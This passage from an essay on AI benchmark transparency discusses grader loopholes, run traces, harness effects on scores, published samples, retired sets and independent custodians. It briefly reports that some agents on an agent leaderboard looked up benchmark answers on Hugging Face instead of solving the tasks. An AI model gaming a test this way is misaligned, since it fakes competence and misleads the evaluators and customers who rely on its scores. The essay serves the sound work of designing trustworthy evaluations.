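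An example from their guide shows the kind of flaw others can find when they can read the grading program. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the guide, agents had to fit curves to peaks in graphene measurements and use those curves to estimate how many defects the material had. A simple program that read off the heights of the peaks, without fitting any curves, got the expected result in all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the final number would have given it full marks, so the team added checks on the fitted curves.

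Detailed records of each run, called traces, are just as informative. In the same example, one model failed 13 times, but 11 of those failures left no results file and only two came from bad curve fits. From the score alone, the model would have seemed bad at science. The summary also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, in which changing only the software around an OpenAI model lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. More time per task reduced the difference. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know these settings.

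Logs can also expose gaming. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* published all its logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. This also shows the weakness of open tests, since an agent can find the answers only if someone has put them online. Publishing a grading program likewise helps honest reviewers find shortcuts in it, but it helps dishonest developers find them too.

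Hugging Face accepts this limit. Its post on publishing evaluation results, *Community Evals*, says that open results won't stop anyone from training on test sets, and that closed tests with published results remain crucial. The company benefits when people share more on its platform, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Open tests are better for finding out why a system fails, but their scores become less reliable when a developer has a lot to gain from scoring well. The guide therefore considers the tasks, software, grader, traces and results separately, and sets out what to publish and what to protect.

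### Samples, retired sets and custodians

An evaluator can give outsiders some of these benefits without publishing the whole live test. The cheapest way is to publish a random sample of the items. If outsiders examine 50 of 400 items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the whole set is faulty. The published items can't count in later rounds, so at $300 each the sample costs $15,000. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample, because the evaluator could choose only its best items. The sample also shows developers the style of the questions, but a good public description of the test's design would already reveal much of that.

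**Releasing retired sets** allows a much fuller check, and the evaluator loses almost nothing if it was going to replace the items anyway. If it also publishes the models' answers, outsiders can remove faulty items and recalculate old rankings. A commitment published before the first round, like the one in a sealed audit, would prove that the released items are the ones the evaluator used. But this check comes late, and by the time someone finds an error, a customer may have bought the wrong system or a regulator may have approved it.

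**Outside experts can review the items in confidence** before the first round, when corrections still help. They see the whole set, but each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. If each of ten reviewers has a 1% chance of leaking the set, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. Giving each reviewer only a tenth of the items doesn't make a leak less likely, but it limits any one leak to 40 items out of 400.

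An **independent custodian** keeps the items, runs the tests and has no stake in who wins. This addresses the problem of power, which the other measures leave largely untouched. NIST comes close to this role in face recognition. In the double-blind pilot, MLCommons supplied the questions and AVERI ran them, so no single organisation did everything, although AVERI had also helped define what counted as a violation. A custodian needs steady funding that doesn't depend on the companies it tests. It also needs rules for handling complaints, because its mistakes are as hard to see as anyone else's.

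An evaluator also needs the right to test. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product it was buying. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies are in a stronger position because procurement rules require their contracts to allow testing. If a developer won't send its model to a custodian, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) suggests combining enclaves, visits to the developer's premises under strict protocols, and confidentiality agreements. For a single small test, a visit and a contract may well be cheaper than an enclave, but the evaluator then has to trust people to follow rules that the enclave would have enforced.
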